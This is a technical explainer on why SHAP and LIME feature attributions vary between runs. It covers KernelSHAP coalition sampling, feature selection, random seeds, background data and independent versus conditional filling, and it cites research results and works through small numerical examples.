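KernelSHAP can give different answers for the same model, input and background rows because each run may evaluate a different random sample of coalitions. With 11 features or fewer, the default settings evaluate every coalition, so sampling causes no variation. With more features, how much the answers vary depends on how strongly the features interact in the model and on how the program chooses and weights coalitions.

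### How KernelSHAP chooses its coalitions

KernelSHAP's regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. A coalition of one feature shows what that feature does alone, and a coalition that lacks only one feature shows what removing it does. Coalitions of half the features mix many effects, and there are far more of them, so each gets a tiny weight. With 20 features, a coalition of size 1 gets 48,620 times the weight of one of size 10.

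With 20 features, there are 1,048,574 coalitions, not counting the empty and full ones, which the regression always fits exactly. SHAP's default budget for that many features is 2,088 coalitions.

*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how version 0.46.0 of the library uses this budget. The program starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and works towards the middle sizes. At each step it calculates the expected number of random draws, out of the remaining budget, that would land on the current small size or the matching large size. If that number is at least as large as the number of coalitions of those sizes, it includes them all. Otherwise it stops enumerating and draws at random from all the remaining sizes.

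With 20 features, the program includes all 40 coalitions of sizes 1 and 19. If it drew the remaining 2,048 at random, an average of 456 would have size 2 or 18. Only 380 such coalitions exist, so the program includes them all. Of the draws then left, an average of 337 would have size 3 or 17, but there are 2,280 coalitions of those sizes, so the program starts sampling.

| Coalition sizes | Coalitions | Share of total weight | Treatment |
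|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 19 | 40 | 29.7% | all included |
| 2 and 18 | 380 | 15.7% | all included |
| 3 and 17 | 2,280 | 11.1% | sampled |
| 4 to 16 | 1,045,874 | 43.6% | sampled |

Every run therefore includes the same 420 coalitions, which carry 45% of the weight. The remaining 1,048,154 coalitions carry the other 55%, and each run makes 1,668 draws from them, equal to about 0.16% of them.

The program then computes the model's average output $v(S)$ for each chosen coalition and finds the attributions $\phi_i$ of the $d$ features that minimise

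$$\sum_S w_S\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

The enumerated coalitions keep their exact weights. The sampled ones divide the remaining weight according to how often the program drew each of them.

### A small example of sampling error

Suppose the model is $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with a fourth feature, $x_4$, that it does not use. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the background row is all zeros. The output is 1 if the first three features are all present and 0 otherwise, so each of them has a Shapley value of 1/3 and $x_4$ has a value of 0.

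Now suppose the budget allows only three coalitions and their complements (the complement of a coalition contains exactly the features it leaves out). For a coalition $S$ with complement $\bar S$, the regression fits best here when the attributions in $S$ add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(S)+v(N)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

This gives 0.5 for $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone and 0 for $x_4$ alone. With three such pairs, the last attribution follows from the constraint that all four add up to 1.

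| Coalitions drawn, with their complements | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {$x_1$}, {$x_2$}, {$x_3$} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {$x_1$}, {$x_2$}, {$x_4$} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| all 14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

One sample gives a large negative score to a feature the model never uses, and the other gives a score of zero to a feature the model depends on. Both sets of scores would pass an additivity check. For a model this small, the library would evaluate all 14 coalitions, but the same kind of error occurs, usually on a smaller scale, when it samples from a million coalitions.

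KernelSHAP gives different answers for the same prediction because the features interact. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that if the model is additive, such as $x_1+x_2+x_3$, KernelSHAP returns the exact values from any sample with enough independent coalitions. When features interact, no additive formula fits all the coalitions, so the best fit depends on which ones are in the sample.

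The error can also spread to features that take no part in the complicated interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich built a function of five features in which the first two interact only with each other and the other three interact strongly. The exact value for the first feature was −0.8153, but KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave −0.8593. The permutation method, which adds features one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order, got the first two features exactly right from one pair of orders. But it was far off on the other three, giving 1.48 for a feature whose exact value was 0.60.

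### Attributions that the library sets to zero

By default, the library also limits how many features can have a non-zero attribution. It selects these features with the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, before it calculates the final values. Since version 0.47.0, the default setting has been `num_features(10)`, which keeps at most ten features. In a 20-feature explanation, at least ten attributions are therefore exactly zero, whatever the model does with those features. The remaining attributions must still add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they include what the dropped features contributed.

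The older default, `auto`, selected features only if less than 20% of all coalitions had been evaluated, and it used a statistical criterion instead of keeping a fixed number of features. With 13 features, the default budget covers about 25% of coalitions, so older versions kept all 13. The current version sets the attributions of three of them to zero. Upgrading can therefore change an explanation even with the same model and data.

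Selection also makes small sampling errors more visible. If the tenth and eleventh features are almost equally important, which one gets a score and which gets a zero is a matter of chance. Setting `l1_reg="num_features(20)"` for a 20-feature model avoids this. A zero under the default settings doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, so a lender can't rely on it to demonstrate that a sensitive column had no influence.

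### Repeated explanations of one input

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the instability in *Shaping Up SHAP*. They explained one row of Dry Bean, a dataset for classifying beans from 16 measurements, 20 times with identical settings. Each explanation used a budget of 200 coalitions and could contain only four features. They measured stability with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that appear in every explanation by the number that appear in any. They got 0.74, where 1 means the same features every time.

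The 0.74 is probably an average, perhaps over pairs of runs, because with four features per explanation the coefficient for a set of 20 runs is either 1 or at most 0.6 (three shared features out of five). If it averages pairs, a typical pair disagreed about one feature in four. The budget was less than a tenth of the default of 2,080 for 16 features, so a default run should be more stable.

Kelodjou and colleagues attributed the differences to the random sampling of coalitions and proposed ST-SHAP, which includes all coalitions of one size before moving to the next and samples only from the first size it can't complete. If the budget exactly completes a size, nothing is random and every run gives the same answer. For 20 features, such budgets include 40, 420 and 2,700 coalitions. Olsen and Jullum tested nearly the same rule and found that it performed well at these budgets but erratically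 at others, so they did not recommend it.

The cheapest deterministic version uses only the coalitions that contain one feature or lack one feature. For each feature $j$ it averages the two effects,

$$\tilde\phi_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{j\})-v(\emptyset)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\bigr],$$

and then adds the same amount to every feature so that the total is right. With 20 features this takes 40 coalitions instead of 2,088. It follows from a theorem of Mayer and Wüthrich that the result is exact if the model has no interactions among three or more features. In the example of $x_1x_2x_3$, it gives 0.375 to each of the first three features and −0.125 to the unused $x_4$, on every run.

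Kelodjou and colleagues compared this first-layer method with exact SHAP values on five datasets. The table gives their averages. Rank agreement is Kendall's coefficient, where 1 means the same order. An $R^2$ of 1 means identical values, and 0 means the method does no better than giving every feature the same score.

| Dataset | Rank agreement, neural network | $R^2$, neural network | $R^2$, random forest |
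|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Movie | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Credit Card | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Dry Bean | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

They conclude that the scores stay very close to the SHAP values, which is fair for the Boston and Movie data. But on the credit card data, the random forest's scores were almost useless as estimates of the exact values, though that comparison used only ten customers. So the method replaces the variation between runs with an error whose size depends on the model.

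### How quickly the error shrinks

An estimate's error consists of variance, which is how far individual runs scatter around their average, and bias, which is how far that average is from the exact value. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction of a census-income model 250 times and found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error was variance. The result held for further examples and two other datasets.

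They also derived a version with no bias at all, but it performed much worse. If $z_i$ is the row of ones and zeros for the $i$-th sampled coalition, KernelSHAP computes

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top,\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\bigl(v(z_i)-v(\emptyset)\bigr).$$

Without the constraint on the sum, the attributions would be $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$. The original version estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ from the same sample, so their errors partly cancel, and for an additive model they cancel completely. The unbiased version loses this cancellation because it replaces $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which is easy to calculate. It needed 24 to 36 times as many samples as the original on three datasets and about 1,270 times as many on the German credit data.

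Covert and Lee proved that the variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions. They observed the same rate for the original version but could not prove it. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it for large samples. Their formula predicted the spread of 1,000 repeated runs well on a four-feature function, even with 256 draws.

Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. With 20 features and 100 background rows, the latter would require about 21 million predictions for one explanation. The library does somewhat better because its error drops sharply whenever the budget is large enough to include every coalition of another size. For 20 features, that next happens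 at about 11,700 coalitions, more than five times the default.

Results for large $n$ don't guarantee anything at a particular budget. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first guarantees for KernelSHAP that hold at finite sample sizes. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample on the order of

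$$\frac{\gamma}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+\eta\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

coalitions. Here $\eta$ depends on the sampling scheme, and $\gamma$ measures how much of the model's behaviour an additive formula cannot reproduce. For the unbiased version, the corresponding term depends on the model's whole output, which fits its poor results. A user cannot calculate $\gamma$, because this would require the output for every coalition. The guarantee therefore confirms that the method converges but does not tell anyone how many coalitions to use.

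Estimating the error from the run itself is more practical. Covert and Lee split the sample into groups, calculate attributions for each group, and scale down the variance between groups to estimate the variance for the full sample. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls to, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. However, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not get the grouping method to work reliably and sometimes got highly inaccurate variances. Resampling the coalitions with replacement, known as bootstrapping, worked better for them. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) adapts the bootstrap to samples in which no coalition occurs twice.

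### Ways to reduce the variance

Paired sampling adds the complement of every sampled coalition. When the regression combines the two outputs, any effect of an interaction between two features cancels out. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact if the model has only pairwise interactions and the sample contains enough independent coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) gives a related explanation, that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features.

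Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that pairing never increases the variance for large samples. However, they compared $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, and the pairs need twice as many model evaluations. The case for pairing with the same number of evaluations therefore rests mainly on experiments, which are convincing. The SHAP library already uses pairing, but Olsen and Jullum found that when the number of features is even, it doesn't pair coalitions that contain exactly half of them. They could not tell whether this was intentional.

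Leverage-score sampling changes how often the program draws coalitions of each size. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, calculated how much influence each coalition has on the regression and showed that every size should get the same number of draws. With 20 features, each size gets 5.3% of the draws, whereas drawing in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights would give 14.8% to size 1 and only 2.8% to size 10. Musco and Witter proved that the number of evaluations their method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, although its accuracy still depends on how far the model is from additive.

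Olsen and Jullum changed the weights instead. In the library, a coalition that the program happens to draw three times counts three times as much as another of the same size that it draws once. This is pure chance, since both deserve the same weight. Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value for a coalition that appears in the sample at all. With paired sampling, $L$ draws in total and a probability $p_S$ of drawing coalition $S$, the weight is proportional to

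$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-2p_S)^{L/2}}.$$

| Change | Compared with | Measured gain | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired sampling (Covert and Lee) | basic KernelSHAP | 2.5 to 14 times fewer samples, 9 on average | LightGBM, CatBoost, logistic regression |
| Leverage-score sampling (Musco and Witter) | SHAP library | about 50% lower squared error on average | XGBoost |
| Expected weights and complete pairing (Olsen and Jullum) | SHAP library | 5% to 50% fewer coalitions | XGBoost, linear regression, random forest |

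These gains do not multiply, because anyone using the SHAP library already has most of the benefit of pairing and cannot get the ninefold saving on top. A 50% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 30%. Musco and Witter's gains varied widely, from 29% on a health survey to 92% on California house prices, with a budget of ten coalitions per feature, which is about a tenth of the default for a 20-feature model.

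Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that leverage-score sampling usually beat sampling by KernelSHAP's weights on real datasets, but they also constructed a model on which KernelSHAP's weights did much better. Those weights do better if the hard-to-fit part of the model's behaviour occurs mostly in very small and very large coalitions.

### Results on neural networks

None of the experiments in the table used a neural network. Musco and Witter chose tree models because TreeSHAP provides exact values for comparison, even with 100 features. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also used tree models for this reason, even to classify images with up to 3,072 input values. They leave open which sampling scheme is best for neural networks. The proofs cover networks, since they depend only on $v(S)$, but the size of the gain depends on the interactions the particular network has learned.

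Control variates are the main exception. Goldwasser and Hooker approximate the model near the input with a simple formula based on its gradients, whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly or estimate very precisely in advance. They then run KernelSHAP on the model and the approximation with the same coalitions. If KernelSHAP overestimates a feature for the approximation, it has probably overestimated it for the model too, so they correct the model's attribution:

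$$\hat\phi_j^{\text{corrected}}=\hat\phi_j^{\text{model}}-\alpha\bigl(\hat\phi_j^{\text{approx}}-\phi_j^{\text{approx}}\bigr).$$

The factor $\alpha$ depends on how closely the two errors move together. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 inputs per dataset 50 times each, with 1,000 coalitions per run. The table shows their results for KernelSHAP on neural networks. "Independent" means they filled in absent features without considering the known ones, as the SHAP library does, and "Correlated" means they took the known features into account.

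| Dataset | Variance reduction, independent | Variance reduction, correlated | Fewer rank changes, independent | Fewer rank changes, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Bank marketing | 25% | 40% | 8% | 13% |
| Breast cancer | 86% | 92% | 55% | 68% |
| Census income | −1% | 51% | 1% | 24% |
| German credit | 80% | 87% | 45% | 60% |

The variance figures are for the five most important features. In the setting that matches the SHAP library, the correction reduced variance greatly on two datasets, modestly on two, and not usefully on the census data. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that networks are often too uneven for a formula based on the model's behavior at one point. The independent version also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. For such models, they suggest measuring how the output changes over larger steps.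 They used this approach on random forests, where it reduced variance by less than 25% on all four real datasets.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) avoids sampling. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, divides a network's input space into regions where the network is nearly linear and calculates upper and lower bounds on the SHAP value in each. Dividing the regions further tightens the bounds until they give the exact value. The paper describes this as a first step towards larger problems, so VeriSHAP is not yet a general replacement for KernelSHAP, but it could be useful for testing sampling methods on networks too large for full enumeration.

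### What a fixed random seed does

A random seed is the starting number for the program's random draws. With the same seed, software and inputs, the program draws the same coalitions and returns the same attributions. SHAP's documentation lists its `seed` parameter as being for reproducibility. Fixing the seed is useful for audits and for finding bugs, but it doesn't make the sample larger or more representative.

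In the $x_1x_2x_3$ example, one seed might produce the sample that wrongly gives −0.5 to the unused feature, and every rerun with that seed would repeat the error. Another seed might give 0 to $x_3$ every time, which is also wrong.

Feature rankings can also change with the seed. Suppose two features have exact attributions of 0.10 and 0.09, and KernelSHAP's standard deviation is 0.02 for each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 36% of seeds put the two features in the wrong order. Fixing the seed makes the order repeatable but no more likely to be correct.

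If a lender resets the random seed to the same value for every applicant, the program may use the same coalitions each time. The errors for different applicants are then correlated, so averaging over many applicants removes less of the error than it would if new coalitions were drawn for each applicant.

Running KernelSHAP with several seeds is more informative. Because its bias is small, the spread between runs is a good guide to the error when feature selection is off. The test doesn't work for the first-layer method, which would give the unused feature −0.125 with every seed.

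## How much does the background data change a SHAP explanation?

A different background can reverse the order of the features in a SHAP explanation, even if the program evaluates every coalition. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$ and the input (1, 1) used earlier, the attributions were 1.5 and 0.5 with the background row (0, 0). With the row (1, 0), the output starts at 1, stays at 1 when $x_1$ joins, and rises to 2 when $x_2$ joins, so the attributions are 0 and 1.

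Both answers are exact. The first explains why the output is 2 rather than 0, and the second why it is 2 rather than 1. In the second case, $x_1$ gets no credit because it has the same value in both rows.

### The background is part of the question

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that the attributions for several background rows are the average of the attributions computed with each row alone. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have the values (0, 0) and half have (1, 0). The exact attributions for this population are 0.75 for each feature. If the bank compares the applicant only with the second group, it gets 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. These attributions explain the model's output relative to that group instead of the whole population, and adding more rows from the group would not change them.

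Even when the population is fixed, random sampling changes the attributions. If the bank draws 100 applicants from the whole population, the number of (0, 0) rows varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The attributions then have standard deviations of 0.075 for $x_1$ and 0.025 for $x_2$. The two features are tied in the population, so which one ranks first in a sample depends on chance. A larger sample reduces this error, but the bank still has to choose which population to sample.

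Merrick and Taly show how much the choice of population can matter in lending. They trained boosted trees on five features from the loan platform Lending Club and explained why the model would reject one high-income borrower, whose predicted probability of default was 0.28.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
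| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last three features seem irrelevant when the background data is all applicants, but they explain 0.07 of the 0.23 difference, almost a third, when it is accepted applicants. The 95% confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error does not explain the change. Someone who asks why a lender turned them down probably wants the second column, because it shows what separates them from the people who got a loan.

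Replacing the full training set with a single reference value changes what the prediction is compared with, not just how long the calculation takes. The usual advice on background data tends to blur this distinction. SHAP's documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. ModelOriented's documentation for the R package kernelshap recommends a single row only where the features have a natural "off" value, such as a blank pixel in an image of a digit. Otherwise it describes 50 to 500 rows as typical.

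Averaging over many background rows can also hide a strong effect. In a model of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. But when they compared the prediction with one background row at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons. Its attributions were positive against some hours and negative against others, and mostly cancelled out in the average.

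### How much random rows matter

For the same bike prediction, a random background of 100 rows gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Merrick and Taly calculate it from the attributions for the $N$ single rows, whose mean is $\bar\phi_i$ and whose standard deviation is $s_i$:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt N}.$$

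Calculating this interval takes no more predictions than an ordinary explanation, but the program has to keep the results for each background row separate. Most users never see the interval because KernelSHAP averages the predictions over the rows before it calculates the attributions. KernelSHAP also warns users who supply more than 100 rows. In an example from InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, 455 rows triggered a warning that recommended using a random sample or a k-means summary.

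In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured how background size affects SHAP explanations of a neural network with two hidden layers that predicted deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and explained 13,476 admissions with DeepExplainer. DeepExplainer doesn't sample coalitions, so the differences between runs came from the background rows.

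Increasing the background data from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the measurement. The overall importance rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and checked how often neighbouring features stayed next to each other in the same order. Their score for this rose from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. These rankings average over all the admissions, which should make them steadier than the ranking for any single patient.

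### Repeated explanations of single cases

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied rankings for single cases. They first posted the paper in January 2026 and revised it in October. The revised version uses four main datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | bad credit risk | 988 | 16 |
| Diabetes | onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 |
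| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | serious late payment | 45,000 | 10 |

They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, an ordinary neural network and an FT-Transformer (a neural network that applies attention to the columns of a table). They explained every test case five times with the same trained model, each time using a new random background of 100 training rows. This gives ten pairs of runs per case.

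Hwang and colleagues simulated a baseline to decide when two runs disagree by a lot. For rankings, they randomly perturbed one common order and measured how much the perturbed versions differed. For the three highest-ranked features, the baseline was so low that a difference of one feature exceeds it, so the percentages are how often two runs produced different top-three sets.

For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of run pairs exceeded the baseline. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and the five runs did not all produce the same leading feature for 67.7% of borrowers. A lender that gives each rejected applicant a main reason could give a different reason after rerunning the explanation, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

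The Euclidean distances between the same explanations looked small, and no pair exceeded that baseline. One reason is that small changes can reorder features. If two features have attributions of 0.012 and 0.010 and swap values, the distance is only 0.003. Another is that the distance baseline is very lenient on this dataset. Hwang and colleagues assume that each explanation spreads a total of 0.4 over the features, whatever the dataset. By their formula, two explanations would have to be about 0.125 apart to exceed the baseline, nearly twice the average default rate of 6.7%, so staying below it is weak evidence of stability.

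High confidence did not guarantee stability either. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (at least 90% or at most 10%) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). On Give Me Some Credit, several types of model had feature rankings that were no more stable for the confident predictions than for the uncertain ones, and sometimes less stable. In German Credit, the FT-Transformer gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs had the same set of top three features. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

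### Background rows, coalitions and training seeds

Hwang and colleagues warn that they did not fully control the random choice of coalitions, because the coalition seed does not govern all of KernelSHAP's internal randomness and they did not verify seed control for the permutation explainer. This matters for German Credit, where KernelSHAP evaluated only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. Even with the whole training set as background, about 9% to 13% of run pairs for the neural networks had different top-three sets, presumably because of coalition sampling.

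Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 covered every coalition. The main result there, the 49%, therefore comes from the background rows, and the warning doesn't weaken it. The same is true of the KernelSHAP results on Diabetes and ACS Income, which have eight features each.

A further test used 278 features from heart recordings and limited KernelSHAP to ten non-zero attributions. The leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. Background rows, coalition sampling and feature selection all contribute to this disagreement, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

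Hwang and colleagues also compared how much explanations change with a new explainer seed and with a new training seed. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which have about 36,000 training rows each, rerunning the explainer changed the explanations more than retraining the model did. On German Credit and Diabetes, with 790 and 313 training rows, retraining generally changed them more. A plausible reason is that more training data makes the retrained models more alike, while the noise from a 100-row background stays the same. But four datasets are too few to establish this, and they don't claim that dataset size is the cause.

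### K-means summaries, compressed backgrounds and larger samples

A k-means summary replaces the training data with a few cluster centres. The SHAP library rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest observed value of that feature, so the row may not match any real person. KernelSHAP gives larger clusters more weight.

The summary makes explanations more repeatable because different seeds tend to produce similar centres. But a nonlinear model's output at the centre of a cluster usually differs from its average output over the cluster. If the background for the earlier example consists of (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the exact attributions at (1, 1) are 0.33 for each feature. A summary with a single centre replaces the three rows with (1, 1), which is the same as the input, so both attributions are 0 on every run.

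Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. K-means backgrounds made explanations vary less between runs, but for many combinations of dataset and model, those explanations were further from the reference than explanations from other ways of choosing the background rows. The reference used the entire training set as background and the same number of coalitions. These comparisons cover only two datasets, Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit. For the neural networks, the model outputs implied by the two sets of explanations sometimes disagreed, by up to 0.22 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so part of the difference may come from the models and not the backgrounds. For the tree models, the outputs matched apart from rounding.

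*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) introduced Compress Then Explain (CTE), which selects real rows instead of constructing new ones. It uses kernel thinning, which looks for a small subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. On a neural network for the Give Me Some Credit dataset, CTE reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 39% compared with random rows, measured against explanations that used a much larger background. The error also varied about half as much between repetitions.

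Smaller errors did not make the rankings stable. The table gives Hwang and colleagues' results for the FT-Transformer with 100 background rows.

| Dataset | Pairs with different leading features, random | Pairs with different leading features, CTE | Cases where the five runs disagree, random | Cases where the five runs disagree, CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
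| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

CTE helped on Give Me Some Credit, but the leading feature still differed across the five runs for most borrowers. On the other two datasets it did slightly worse than random rows, by only four applicants and three patients. CTE is a reasonable replacement for random rows on a large dataset, but it's still necessary to check how much the explanation varies between runs.

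Using more background rows helped more. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 random rows to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. The number of predictions rose in proportion, to about 1.6 million per explanation. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced the disagreement to 0% after rounding, so there is little reason to sample the background for a dataset that small.

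### Should absent features depend on the present ones?

Even with a fixed background, researchers disagree about how to fill in absent features. KernelSHAP fills them in independently of the present features, whereas conditional filling uses only values that are plausible given those features. If $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the absent features, the two rules are

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

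Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent filling with an example. The model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1), independent filling gives attributions of 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Conditional filling gives 0.25 to each because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so it credits a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues regard an explanation as an experiment on the model's inputs, in which one input can be set without changing the others.

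Conditional filling can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that accepts men and rejects everyone else, in a population where all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, conditional filling attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, while independent filling attributes 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional filling. Independent filling can create a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a neural network may behave erratically on a row so unlike its training data. To test how often this makes explanations wrong, they generated data with 20 features that normally agree, plus outliers in which the first five break the pattern. A tree-based detector found every outlier. But under independent filling, those five features did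 not have the five largest attributions in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds when there was more. Conditional filling made far fewer errors, but the test favoured it because the researchers had generated the data and could use the true conditional distributions.

They also show that independent filling can hide discrimination. They fine-tuned a census-income network to suppress its dependence on sex, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. The importance of sex fell to zero under independent filling but changed little under conditional filling. The network can still make nearly the same decisions by using other columns that reveal a person's sex.

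Independent filling shows whether the model uses a column, while conditional filling shows whether the column carries information about the model's output. A lender checking for discrimination needs both, because a score of zero for the sensitive column under independent filling does not rule out discrimination through related columns, and a large score under conditional filling does not prove that the model uses the sensitive column.

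Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, therefore recommend choosing between independent and conditional filling according to purpose. In a loan experiment, they set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Independent filling gave much better rankings for lowering risk, as expected, because in their linear model its attributions equal the exact change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit among genes with similar activity.

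Other researchers have looked for a compromise. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) find that conditional filling depends too much on the data distribution. They therefore modify independent filling to evaluate the model only where real data occur. *RelShap* (2026) excludes impossible combinations, such as an age of 35 with the life stage "older", and works with either filling rule.

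Conditional filling is also harder, because it requires estimating the distribution of the absent features for every coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still calls it standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP use independent filling by default. Two papers that both report "SHAP values" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

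Conditional filling also doesn't make the explanations fully repeatable. Hwang and colleagues compared conditional and independent filling for 79 Diabetes patients, with five runs each. For the FT-Transformer, the leading feature varied between runs for 8 patients under conditional filling and 11 under independent filling. For the ordinary neural network, it varied for 10 and 13 patients, respectively. The conditional runs used all 313 training rows and the independent runs used only 100, so the small improvement may have come from the extra data.

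## Why do LIME explanations change?

A LIME explanation can change when the program draws new random samples, when the kernel width changes, or when the user asks for a different number of samples or features. With enough samples, repeated runs agree, but their result still depends on the kernel width, much as a SHAP result depends on the background data.

### How LIME explains one row of a table

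According to its documentation, LIME by default divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then generates 5,000 rows. For each value in a row, it picks one of the column's bins at random, each with about a one-in-four chance, and draws from a truncated normal distribution within that bin. It samples each column independently, so columns that are correlated in the training data are uncorrelated in the samples. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this as one reason LIME's explanations can be inconsistent.

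The model predicts an output for each generated row, but the linear fit doesn't use the generated values. It uses a 1 for each column whose value is in the same bin as the applicant's and a 0 for each column whose value is not. If $m$ of the $d$ columns are in a different bin, the row gets the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.75\sqrt{d},$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. A row that matches the applicant's bins in every column has a weight of 1. A row that matches in none still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. The default explanation is therefore much less local than LIME's name suggests.

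LIME then chooses which features to report, ten by default. To report more than six, it fits a model on all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. To report six or fewer, it adds features one at a time, so going from six to seven also changes the selection method. The final coefficients come from ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

With many samples, a feature's coefficient is roughly the average prediction when the feature is in the applicant's bin minus the average prediction when it is not. Suppose the model is $f = x$ and the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. An applicant with $x = 0.5$ is in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average is 2.5. The average over the other three bins is −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33. An applicant with $x = -0.5$ is almost identical but is in the bin from −5 to 0, so the coefficient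 is −3.33.

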